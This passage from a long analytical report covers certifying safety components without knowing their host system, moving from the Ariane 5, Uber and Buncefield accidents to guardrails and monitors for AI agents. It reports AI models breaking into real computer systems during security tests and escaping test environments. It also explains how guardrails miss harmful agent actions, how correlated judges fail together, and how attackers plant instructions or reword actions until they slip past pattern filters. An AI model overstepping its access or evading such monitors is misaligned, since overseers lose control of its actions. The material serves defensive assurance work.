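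Engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion might fail and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and believed that these values were either physically limited or well within the margin. Project partners at several contractual levels agreed to this decision. But Lions found no direct justification for it in the code, and the volume of documentation hid it from outside reviewers. The board also found no evidence that anyone had checked the three unprotected variables against a flight path.

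Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number exceeded the limit and the conversion failed. The unit's specification required it to shut down after any such error, on the assumption that errors come from random hardware faults and that a backup unit can take over. But the backup ran the same software and had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke apart.

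The supplier had followed its specification, including the instruction to shut down. The specification was deficient because the partners had agreed to leave out the Ariane 5 flight path. As a result, the supplier tested rigorously for conditions such as the physical environment, but never for the flight path that led to the failure.

According to Lions, engineers could have exposed the fault with a fairly simple test: putting the unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated acceleration signals for the predicted flight. It would have been even easier to compare the largest value the software could handle with the largest value the new flight path would produce. That comparison required a written limit, but the unit's specification did not list such restrictions. The board thought declaring them should be mandatory for every device on which a mission depends.

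The project could also have found the fault when it simulated complete flights on the ground. Engineers had planned to include the real units, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because they considered the units fully qualified and partly because the real ones would have made the simulation harder and less precise. Lions accepts that these reasons were technically valid. But a system test is also supposed to show that the parts work together in the particular application, and neither the unit's own qualification nor its record on Ariane 4 had shown that. After the accident, engineers ran the software with the actual flight path and reproduced the failure.

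The reviewers' mistake is understandable. In a programme of this size, they deal with thousands of potential failures, and the board acknowledged that an error like this one is hard to spot. Reviewers can find such an error much more easily if they have a list of the values on which the part depends.

### The brakes that Uber switched off

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car that Uber was developing struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and computers. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash.

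Volvo had built the car with its own safety component, which monitored the road ahead, warned the driver of an impending collision and braked automatically if the driver did not respond. The version in this car could also detect pedestrians and cyclists. Volvo had designed it for a car with a human driver, on two assumptions that Uber's equipment violated. The first was that no other radar in the car would use the same frequencies. The second was that no other computer would send emergency braking commands, since the brake module had no rule for choosing between two commands.

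Unlike the installer and the operator at Buncefield, Volvo and Uber knew about the component's assumption. They judged the two systems incompatible, and Volvo enabled Uber to set up the car to switch off Volvo's system whenever Uber's was driving. This was a reasonable way to prevent interference, but it also removed the component's protection, leaving Uber's system and the person in the driver's seat to do its job.

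Uber's system was a poor substitute. It first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not predict where she was going. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because the company was worried about false alarms. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision, not if it could only make the collision less severe. The car was still travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

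Uber was relying on the human operator to intervene, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. The absence of Volvo's system was therefore one of several conditions that made the death possible, and the investigators treated it as the loss of a layer of protection.

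Volvo later simulated what its system would have done in 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. In 17 of them the car avoided her, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. These results favour Volvo, which ran the simulations itself and assumed that the sensors worked ideally. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the top speed at which the system was meant to protect pedestrians. But independent tests by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, support Volvo's results. Thatcham recreated the crash on a closed track with a moving dummy, and the NTSB reports that the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

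Before switching off Volvo's system, Uber could have listed everything that system did and checked whether something else would do each thing at least as well. The list would have shown that Volvo's system braked to lessen an unavoidable impact and Uber's did not. It would also have shown how much depended on one person's attention, because Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one a few months before the crash.

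Experience on the road could not replace this comparison. Uber's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times, and operators had occasionally encountered pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, yet Uber's system had no function for anticipating such crossings. As with the Ariane 4 flights, long use was weak evidence of how the system would handle a condition that had seldom or never arisen.

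Uber later solved the incompatibility by changing the frequency of its own radars and working with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes priority. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, Volvo's system stayed on while Uber's was driving. Uber had also removed the one-second delay. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this doesn't show that the delay had been unnecessary at 45 mph.

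### Where control systems go wrong

Three accidents cannot show which stage of a project causes the most trouble. The best-known attempt to find out is HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a booklet about failures of control systems. Its analysis dates from the first edition of 1995. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) explains that the booklet describes 12 incidents in detail and summarises 22 more. The 12 include fatal crushing, an amputation, releases of gas and a drilling rig that tilted. HSE assigned each of the 34 incidents to the phase of the system's life in which its primary cause arose:

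| Phase | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 21% |

Specification is by far the largest category. In these incidents, people mainly went wrong in what they asked the system to do, so a component could meet its specification and still contribute to the accident. This matters for out-of-context certification because the supplier has to guess the specification. Changes after commissioning are the second largest category. Together with operation and maintenance, they account for about a third of the incidents. These arose after the system had passed whatever initial checks its owner made.

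The sample of 34 incidents is too small for precise conclusions. Even if it were random, the true share attributed to specification could plausibly lie anywhere between about 29% and 61%. It was probably not random, because HSE's purpose was to raise awareness with instructive cases. The consultancy Adelard (2002) described plans for a successor to the study with more incidents, organised around the industrial standard IEC 61508. HSE still describes the original findings as valid, although control systems have changed a great deal since 1995.

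Assigning one primary cause to each incident also hides how causes combine. Ariane 5 fits fairly well under specification, because the project left the flight path out of the specification. But Buncefield could go under design, because the lever had a dangerous position that served no purpose; under installation, because Motherwell left out the padlock; under maintenance, because staff left the lever unsecured after tests; or even under change after commissioning, because the switch was a replacement. Two careful analysts could easily put it in different rows of the table.

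### Four kinds of broken assumption

For someone certifying a component, it is more useful to sort the failures by what the component needed from its surroundings. The three accidents contain four kinds of broken assumption, and each could also occur with the office guardrail:

| What the component needs | How it failed in the accidents | How it could fail in an office |
|---|---|---|
| People set it up correctly and keep it that way | Nobody fitted the padlock at Buncefield | After a test, someone leaves the guardrail recording harmful calls without blocking them |
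| Conditions stay within its limits | Ariane 5 gained velocity faster than the software could handle | The agent writes a command too long for the judge to read in full |
| Other parts do not interfere | Uber's radars and braking commands conflicted with Volvo's | Another program alters a tool call after the guardrail has approved it |
| Something else takes over when it stops or waits | Ariane's backup had the same fault, and Uber's operator was not watching | The guardrail refers doubtful calls to an employee who approves everything |

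These assumptions need different checks. An integrator can discover a missing padlock by inspecting the installed part. The integrator may be able to spot an exceeded limit on paper, if the supplier has stated the limit and the integrator knows the range of conditions in the new system. Finding interference usually requires running the parts together. Checking that something else will take over when the component stops or holds back involves making it do so on purpose and watching whether the replacement acts. A second copy of the same component is a poor replacement because it is likely to fail on the same input, as the Ariane backup did. Two guardrails that use the same language model as judge could share this weakness.

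The accidents also differ in how much a better safety manual would have helped. At Buncefield, one sentence explaining that the switch might not work without the padlock could have been enough if Motherwell and the operator had read it. In the Ariane project, a stated limit would have given reviewers something to compare with the flight path. In Tempe, both companies already knew about the incompatibility, so writing it down would have added little. Uber lacked an adequate replacement for the protection it had switched off. A supplier can tell the integrator that a guardrail must stay on, but the integrator still has to decide what will protect the system if it turns the guardrail off.

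A few well-documented disasters cannot show how often assumptions fail. Investigators rarely study installations where someone violated an assumption and nothing happened, or where the integrator checked everything properly. For example, nobody has published how many other depots had left out the padlock. These cases therefore cannot show how much a missing padlock raised the risk, or how many accidents careful integration has prevented. Hindsight also makes the decisive assumption look more obvious than it was to engineers who had thousands of others to consider.

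The technology also differs. A lever is either in the right position or it isn't, and an integer has an exact maximum. A language-model judge may have no sharp limit, and its detection rate may fall gradually as an agent's tasks become less like those in the judge's tests. The supplier could then list every assumption it knows of and still be unable to say exactly where the guarantee ends.

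## Deciding what can be claimed without knowing the agent

The overall share of harmful actions a safety component catches depends on the mix of demands the agent produces, as the test results for Anthropic's guardrail showed. A supplier would like to print a single figure on the certificate, such as "catches 94% of harmful actions", but a buyer that expects 6% of its own agent's demands to get through will usually be wrong.

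### One guardrail and two agents

Suppose the office guardrail catches 99% of destructive file operations, 90% of attempts to send data to outsiders, and 50% of business actions that are permitted but wrong. These numbers are hypothetical, but the order is plausible, since an improper refund can look exactly like a proper one. Let cₖ be the detection rate for demands of kind k, and wₖ the share of an agent's demands that belong to that kind. The overall detection rate is then

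Σ wₖcₖ = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃.

The supplier can measure the detection rates. The shares depend on the agent's model, its tools and the work its owner gives it.

Agent A is clumsy. It produces one demand per 1,000 actions: 70% are destructive file operations, 25% are data leaks and 5% are wrong business actions. Agent B runs on a better model and produces half as many demands, but its mix is 20%, 30% and 50%. The overall detection rates are

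Agent A: 0.70 × 0.99 + 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.943

Agent B: 0.20 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.718

In 100,000 actions, the two firms can expect the following:

| Kind of harm | Detection rate | Agent A: demands | Agent A: missed | Agent B: demands | Agent B: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive file operations | 99% | 70 | 0.7 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Data sent to outsiders | 90% | 25 | 2.5 | 15 | 1.5 |
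| Wrong business actions | 50% | 5 | 2.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Total | | 100 | 5.7 | 50 | 14.1 |

With the guardrail, Agent B errs half as often as Agent A but does about two and a half times as much harm, if every miss counts equally. Without the guardrail, Agent B would be safer. An owner of Agent B who relied on the 94.3% measured with Agent A would have expected about three misses instead of fourteen.

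A lower detection rate does not always mean more harm. Suppose Agent B produced only five wrong business actions, as Agent A does. The guardrail's detection rate would be 86%, still lower than with Agent A, but it would miss only 4.1 demands. While the detection rate for each kind of demand stays fixed, harm can increase only if the agent produces more demands of at least one kind. That could easily happen with a better agent, because its owner may trust it with more refunds and contracts.

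### A monitor that worked less well as the driver improved

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in simulated driving. They tested the argument that if engineers know how often a self-driving system gets into danger and what share of dangers a separate monitor catches, they can multiply the two and avoid most of the testing of the complete car. By the same argument, engineers could keep changing the driving system as long as the monitor's detection rate stayed the same.

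In the simulation, a neural network drove the car. The monitor measured the distance and speed of objects ahead with a laser scanner, which the network did not use, and braked if a crash was imminent. It used no machine learning. Terrosi and colleagues saved the network at five stages of its training and sent each version on the same 2,400 trips, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations.

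Each version first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the recorded trips with the monitor, which could brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. They counted any earlier alert as a false alarm. The detection rate was the share of crashes that the monitor prevented. In default traffic, the results were as follows:

| Training stage | Crashes per km without the monitor | Detection rate | Crashes per km with the monitor |
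|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

By the last stage, the network crashed less than a third as often as at the first, but the detection rate had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57. With the monitor, the car was slightly less safe at stage 5 than at stage 2. In default traffic the difference was only 4%, which could be chance, but it went the same way at all four traffic levels. It was largest with twice as many vehicles on the road, where the stage 5 network crashed 26% less often than the stage 2 network without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. Crashes the monitor could prevent fell from about 0.52 to 0.31 per kilometre, while crashes it could not prevent rose from 0.17 to 0.20. Agent B differs from Agent A in the same way.

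Across the four traffic levels, the monitored car crashed an average of 0.154 times per kilometre at stage 2 and 0.174 times at stage 5. An assessor who measured the detection rate at stage 2 and assumed it stayed constant would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for stage 5, which is 39% too low.

Terrosi and colleagues claim only that better driving can make the monitored car less safe. They say their experiment does not show how common this is, and they would like others to repeat the training many times to find out. They stopped the training early, so the car crashed far more often than any real one, and they warn against applying their numbers elsewhere. Their method also prevented the monitor from causing accidents, although a car that brakes hard for no reason can be hit from behind. The monitor made every version of the car safer, so the results are not a reason to leave it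 out.

Even with these limits, the experiment is relevant to certifying a component out of context. The five stages are like five customers who buy the same monitor. Its detection rate ranged from 0.54 to 0.76 across stages and traffic levels. A supplier who had tested the monitor with only one customer could not have known its rate for the others. The same problem arises when a customer updates its agent.

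### Stating a rate for each kind of harm

The supplier can address this by publishing the rate for each kind of harm. The integrator then estimates how many demands of each kind its agent will produce and adds up the misses, as in the table for Agents A and B. Each party provides the numbers it can know. The method works if each kind is uniform, meaning that the guardrail catches the same share of that kind whichever agent produces it.

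A single kind of harm usually includes cases that differ in how easy they are to catch. "Data sent to outsiders" covers both an email with a customer list attached, which most guardrails would catch, and a change to a folder's sharing settings that exposes the same list. If an agent leaks data mostly through sharing settings, the guardrail may catch far fewer than 90% of its leaks. The catch rate for a kind of harm is an average over narrower kinds, so it still depends on how often the agent causes each of them.

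For instance, Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a guardrail made of 174 text patterns on three collections of agent actions. It missed about 6% of the actions it should have blocked in two collections and 53% in the third, which covered areas such as cloud accounts and databases. The guardrail's developers had used the first two collections to tune or extend the patterns, so the 6% makes the guardrail look better than it is. A supplier who used the results from those two collections to advertise a 94% detection rate for "dangerous actions" would have badly misled a customer whose agent manages cloud accounts.

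A supplier can divide the kinds more finely, but each kind then needs its own tests. To show with 95% confidence that the guardrail misses fewer than 1% of demands of a given kind, the supplier needs about 300 test demands of that kind without a miss. Three kinds require about 900 tests, and fifty require about 15,000. Someone also has to find the right divisions. In the driving simulation, every failure was a collision, and it might not have been obvious beforehand which collisions the monitor would handle badly.

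### Promising a minimum

The supplier can also guarantee the catch rate for the worst kind of demand. An average cannot be lower than the smallest number in it, so the office guardrail catches at least 50% of demands whatever the mix. This holds only if the rates are right and every demand belongs to one of the three kinds. The guarantee is conservative. For Agent A, it allows up to 50 misses in 100,000 actions, although the expected number is 5.7.

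An assumption of use can make the guarantee stronger. Suppose the supplier requires that wrong business actions make up at most a fifth of the agent's demands. The detection rate is then at least

0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.82.

Agent A easily meets this condition. Agent B does not, so its owner would have to remove some of its business tasks, add another check for those tasks, or accept the weaker guarantee.

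The supplier could instead exclude wrong business actions from the guarantee. The guaranteed minimum would then rise from 50% to 90% without any change to the product, but the integrator would have to handle those actions another way. Buyers who compare certificates therefore need to check which harms each figure covers.

For some customers, the supplier can do the most good by improving the guardrail on the kind of demand it handles worst. If the guardrail caught 70% of wrong business actions instead of 50%, Agent B's expected misses would fall from 14.1 to 9.1. If it instead caught every destructive file operation, they would fall only to 14.0. A supplier who tested mainly with agents like Agent A might not notice this, because wrong business actions would be only 5% of the demands in its tests.

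The minimum matters most if someone is attacking the agent. An attacker who can plant instructions in the agent's mail controls the mix of demands and would choose the kind the guardrail catches least often. Even that rate may be too optimistic, because the attacker can keep rewording the instructions until a harmful action gets through. Yang did not test attackers who adapt this way, and warns that someone who knows the text patterns can write an action that matches none of them.

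### A monitor that may be perfect

The mix of demands matters because the guardrail misses some of them. If it never missed a certain kind of demand, it would detect 100% of that kind with every agent. Nobody can be certain that a component is perfect, but an engineer might reasonably be 99% confident that a very simple one is. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to use such confidence.

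The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. It has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults, so it was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

If two such systems failed independently, engineers could multiply their failure probabilities. But experiments have repeatedly shown that programs fail together more often than this predicts. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program without communicating, and the programs failed together far more often than by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers, running 48 programs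 on a million test cases. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Redundancy still helped, since single programs failed on 387 cases on average and groups of three that decided by majority vote failed on 131.

Programs fail together partly because some cases are harder than others. Imagine two guardrails that never miss an easy demand and each miss 20% of the hard ones. If half of all demands are hard, each guardrail misses 10% overall, and multiplication predicts that both miss 1%. But both miss 4% of the hard half, which is 2% of all demands. They miss twice as many together as predicted, even though neither has any influence on the other. In general,

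P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two overall failure probabilities, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the probabilities of failing on a particular demand. The covariance measures how far the two components find the same demands difficult. An assessor rarely knows it. For a guardrail sold separately, it also depends on which demands the agent produces.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by considering whether the simple system is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. Let p be the probability that the complex system fails on a random demand, and let q be the probability that the simple system is imperfect. The combined system can fail only if both systems fail, and the simple system can fail only if it is imperfect. The probability that both fail is therefore no greater than the probability that the complex system fails and the simple one is imperfect.

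These last two events are independent once p and q are known. Either the simple system has a fault or it doesn't, and this is the same for every demand. Knowing that it has one says nothing about whether the next demand will defeat the complex system. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, compare the situation to drawing one ball from an urn of possible demands and another from an urn of programs that the developers might have written. The result is

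P(both fail) ≤ p × q.

This bound is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect simple system fails every time the complex one does. If p is one in 1,000 and q is one in 100, the bound is one in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby add a further one in 100,000 for flaws common to both systems, such as a misunderstanding of what the reactor needs. They also intend this allowance to cover any connection between the assessors' doubts about the two systems. The total is about one failure in 50,000 demands.

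They then extend the argument to a monitor that watches a working system. The rate of failures that the monitor does not catch is at most

M + F × q,

where F is how often the working system does what the monitor should prevent, q is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures caused by anything the two share, such as a sensor. In the office, the agent is the working system and the guardrail is the monitor. This suits out-of-context certification because q does not depend on the mix of demands. The supplier can estimate it without knowing the agent, and the integrator can estimate F and M.

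If a fixed rule is meant to block every call to delete a file in the accounts folder, but has a 1% chance of being imperfect, and an agent attempts ten such deletions in 100,000 actions, the bound is 0.1 deletions plus M. A judge with a 99% detection rate would let through the same number on average, but it will eventually miss a deletion at any customer whose agent attempts enough of them. The rule will probably never miss one at any customer, but if it is flawed, every customer has the same flaw. A supplier with thousands of customers should therefore worry more about the 1% than the average suggests.

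### Why this suits some rules but no known classifier

The argument requires a component that might be perfect. If a component has already missed a demand, q is 1 and the bound gives it no credit. Nobody could therefore use the bound for Anthropic's guardrail, which missed some real cases of overstepping but clearly prevents a lot of harm. Under Littlewood and Rushby's approach, a single failure in the final assessment ends a component's claim to perfection, and the developers have to replace it. A classifier or a language-model judge also has no exact specification against which anyone could prove it correct.

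Littlewood and Rushby consider values of q between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for thoroughly verified software, which could include a fixed rule. They admit that assessors had no experience of assigning such probabilities, so these values are educated guesses.

Testing alone cannot justify a small q. A program that fails once in a billion demands will pass any realistic test, just as a perfect one will. Zhao and colleagues found that if an assessor starts with only limited assumptions, confidence in perfection may not rise at all, however many tests the program passes. They therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", meaning a failure probability below some tiny number ε. If q is now the probability that the component is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

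ε(1 − q) + pq.

Tests can support a claim of quasi-perfection, but only slowly. In one illustration, where ε is one in a million, the upper limit on q is 0.78 after one successful test, 0.74 after 100,000, and about 0.0001 after ten million. A supplier must therefore get most of its confidence from the rule's simplicity and from proof.

The right ε depends on how many demands the component will face. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a reactor protection system that faces about 100 demands in its lifetime. An ε of one in 10,000 gives it a 99% chance of never failing. Suppose 1,000 firms install a guardrail rule and each produces 100 relevant demands a year for five years. The rule then faces 500,000 demands, and needs an ε of about one in 50 million to have the same 99% chance of never failing.

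A rule can also meet its specification perfectly and still be a poor test for the danger. Littlewood and Rushby describe the 1997 incident on American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 with a monitor that checked for faults in the aircraft's data network. The monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to regain control. It had worked as specified, but its designers had chosen a poor sign of faulty data. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that perfection is the wrong measure of how well a property matches a danger, because the match can be better on some demands than on others.

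Similarly, the rule for the accounts folder may block every delete call but do nothing about a script that overwrites the files. The supplier can therefore claim near-perfection only for delete calls, and the integrator has to find out what share of destructive operations are delete calls. The agent's mix of demands matters again, but the integrator may be able to determine it from the agent's tools. If the agent can change files only through a tool that creates, reads and deletes them, and cannot run scripts or overwrite anything, the rule covers every way it could destroy the accounts.

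### Failures shared by components built on the same model

For a language-model judge, the supplier has to rely on measured detection rates. These can also depend on whether the agent and the judge run on the same model. A model that wrongly treats a refund as proper when proposing it may make the same mistake when reviewing it. Sharing a model could therefore lower the detection rate for every kind of harm, so publishing a separate rate for each kind would not solve the problem unless the supplier had measured those rates on agents that share the judge's model.

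*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) warns that this can happen even with models from different companies, because they may share training data, design choices or evaluation methods.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, August 2026) measured how often two agents fail together. In each mission, one agent handed its work to another, and fixed code checked whether each agent had followed the rules of the task, such as a shop's refund policy or a bank's transaction limits. The experiment covered 18,000 missions, 6,000 for each of three model pairings. The first agent always ran on the same small Mistral model, while the second ran on that model, a different Mistral model or a Google model.

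When both agents ran on the same model, one failed on 39.4% of missions and the other on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. When at least one agent failed, both failed 90% of the time.

Part of this overlap could arise because a bad result from the first agent makes the second agent's job harder. But Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested agents that worked separately and never saw each other's results. In one such arrangement, two agents on the same model still failed together on about 84% of the missions where at least one failed.

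Using a different model for the second agent weakened the association but did not remove it. Choosing that model from a different company made no further reliable difference. However, the replacement models may have differed in ability, and Bhardwaj and colleagues could not fully separate this from the effect of using another model. The experiment also used mostly small models, covered only two fields of work, and ran on a single day. Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote both the task rules and the scoring code themselves.

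The 90% figure does not hold for every pair of agents either. In a smaller test with the stronger model Grok 4.5 as the first agent, both agents failed on only 29% of the missions on which at least one failed. More importantly for guardrails, every pair consisted of two agents doing tasks. A judge reviews tasks instead, and a model reviewing a refund may catch a mistake that it would make when issuing one. The experiment gives good reason to test for shared failures, but it does not measure what fraction of an agent's mistakes a judge on the same model would miss.

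*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), presented at a leading machine-learning conference, provides better-established evidence. It compares the answers of more than 350 models across three datasets. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another set, answered by 349 models, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance.

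Models from the same company tended to agree more on these two sets, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This suggests that better models will not automatically be more independent of each other. But the 60% covers only questions both models got wrong, so it is not the chance that a judge misses an agent's error.

Kim and colleagues also had each model grade others by comparing their answers with its own. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. This is closer to a judge reviewing an agent, although a guardrail's judge decides whether to permit an action instead of comparing answers.

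Yang provides direct evidence on guardrails by checking which of 560 harmful actions got past more than one of them. Two judges built on different models from the same company each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. The guardrail based on text patterns missed 13.4% by itself. When it was combined with one of the judges, 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. These figures count an action as caught if the guardrail refers it to a person, which overstates the protection if that person approves everything.

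A rule and a judge therefore complemented each other much better than two judges did. Yang does not claim that their failures are independent, because there was too little data to establish it. Yang also could not tell how much of the overlap between judges came from difficult cases and how much from weaknesses the models share. Pairing judges from different companies brought no clear advantage, which agrees with the result of Bhardwaj and colleagues. An integrator who buys a second judge from another company may get less extra protection than expected.

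Adding more judges has the same limit. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied ten language-model judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21. Together they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for n equally correlated measurements, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), gives the same result.

A guardrail's detection rate is also a poor measure of what it adds to a customer's existing protection. When Yang extended the text patterns with rules for cloud services, their miss rate fell by a fifth, but they caught no more of the harmful actions that three judges had missed. A much cruder list of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions on its own but caught a few that the judges had missed. The supplier cannot certify this added protection because it depends on the customer's other safeguards.

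A supplier can, however, test for failures that the judge shares with agents. It can collect demands from agents built on many models, including the judge's own, and report a detection rate for each model. If the judge catches a much smaller share of the mistakes made by agents that run on its own model, the supplier should guarantee only that lower rate, unless the safety manual excludes such agents.

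## Writing down the assumptions and the guarantee

A supplier that has measured its guardrail's detection rates still has to tell the integrator when those rates apply. It can do this with a safety contract, which states that if certain assumptions hold, the component guarantees a certain property. The idea comes from computer science, where it lets teams develop parts of a system without knowing the details of each other's work.

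Two companies can easily lose track of an assumption they share only informally. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access. A written condition, such as "the partner blocks all outgoing connections, and Anthropic attempts one before each run", would have given both companies something to check.

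In *Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context*, Hodge, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) write every contract in the same form: if a condition holds, the component provides a property with a stated confidence. In their example, a supplier guarantees with 99% confidence that a pressure sensor is accurate to 0.1% if the temperature is above −20°C. The supplier includes the temperature condition because it knows the sensor performs worse in severe cold. The confidence depends on how much evidence the supplier has from tests and sensors already in use.

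A guardrail's supplier has to distinguish the detection rate, which is a property of the guardrail, from the confidence, which describes the evidence for that rate. Suppose one guardrail catches 9 of 10 test demands and another catches 900 of 1,000. Both have a measured rate of 90%, but with 95% confidence the supplier can guarantee a detection rate of only at least 61% for the first and 88% for the second.

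A guarantee about a component is also narrower than the safety requirement it supports. Hodge and colleagues tested a system that stops driverless factory vehicles before they enter a danger zone. The maker of the location tags reports that 98% of positions are accurate to within 30 cm, so the researchers added a 30 cm buffer. But where a vehicle stops also depends on its speed and control software, which the tag maker does not know.

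In *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024) divide the safety argument between the guarantee and the assumptions. One part shows that the component provides its guarantee if the assumptions hold, and the supplier can write it alone. Another shows, for each assumption, that something in the real system makes it true. For example, the office guardrail's supplier might assume that no mail leaves unchecked, and the integrator might support this by showing that the mail server accepts messages only from the guardrail. McGeorge and Glomsrud also want an explicit reason why each method of gathering evidence suits the claim. Without one, a buyer cannot judge how far results from a thousand artificial data leaks apply to real ones.

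### Strong and weak contracts

*Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, by Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, distinguishes "strong" and "weak" contracts. A strong contract contains assumptions that every system must meet and guarantees that always apply. A weak contract adds a further guarantee for systems that also meet further assumptions, which matter only to customers who need that guarantee. "Weak" means optional, and the guarantee can still be very demanding.

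The example is a controller for the lifting arm of a wheel loader, a construction machine with a bucket at the front. When the driver presses a button, the controller moves the arm to a stored position. One strong contract requires the integrator to set a speed limit of at most 20 km/h, and guarantees that the controller switches off above that limit. A weak contract guarantees that the arm stops within 0.04 radians (about 2.3 degrees) of the stored position, assuming that the angle sensor is accurate to 0.02 radians, the hydraulics add an error of at most 0.01, and the stored position is exact. The remaining 0.01 is the controller's own error.

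Šljivo and colleagues then put the controller into two machines. The larger one works on closed sites, where precision is not a safety matter, so its integrator can ignore the weak contract and its customer doesn't have to pay for the extra precision. The smaller one often works near the public, so its integrator fits a better angle sensor, adds a code that detects changes to the stored position, and lowers the speed limit to 10 km/h.

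The contracts fit into the out-of-context procedure of ISO 26262 in three phases:

| Phase | Work under ISO 26262 | Work on the contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary contracts | The supplier assumes a surrounding system and derives safety requirements | It drafts at least one contract for each requirement |
| Production | The supplier develops and tests the part | It replaces target values with measured ones and attaches the evidence |
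| Use and maintenance | The integrator compares the assumed requirements with the real ones | It checks every strong contract and the weak ones it needs, then builds its safety argument from those that hold |

The contracts supply some of the detailed guidance that practitioners found lacking in ISO 26262, but an engineer still has to match the assumed requirements to the real ones. Šljivo and colleagues acknowledge that some assumptions are hard to express in formal notation, so people still have to review them. Their example shows that the method can accommodate two different machines, but they did not measure whether integrators who use it find more mistakes.

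### What an agent guardrail has to assume

The guarantee assumes that every action that could do harm passes through the guardrail. To check this, the integrator can list every way the agent could change or send something, try a harmless action by each route, and look for it in the guardrail's log. Monitors depend on the same assumption. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for break-ins through about 141,000 test transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, where Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

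The guardrail must also receive the context it needs, in the format it was designed for. A judge cannot recognise an improper refund if its input doesn't show that someone has revoked the agent's authority to issue refunds. To check this, the integrator can replay recorded calls and compare what the guardrail received with what the tool received.

A guardrail has to block an action in time to prevent harm. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) explains that the company sometimes runs its internal safety model in the background to avoid making users wait, and can still intervene if the model finds something unsafe. This makes sense for a chat message, which the company can withdraw, but not for a bank transfer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks attempts to escape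 a test environment before the tool call runs. An integrator can test whether a tool call waits for the guardrail's answer by deliberately delaying that answer.

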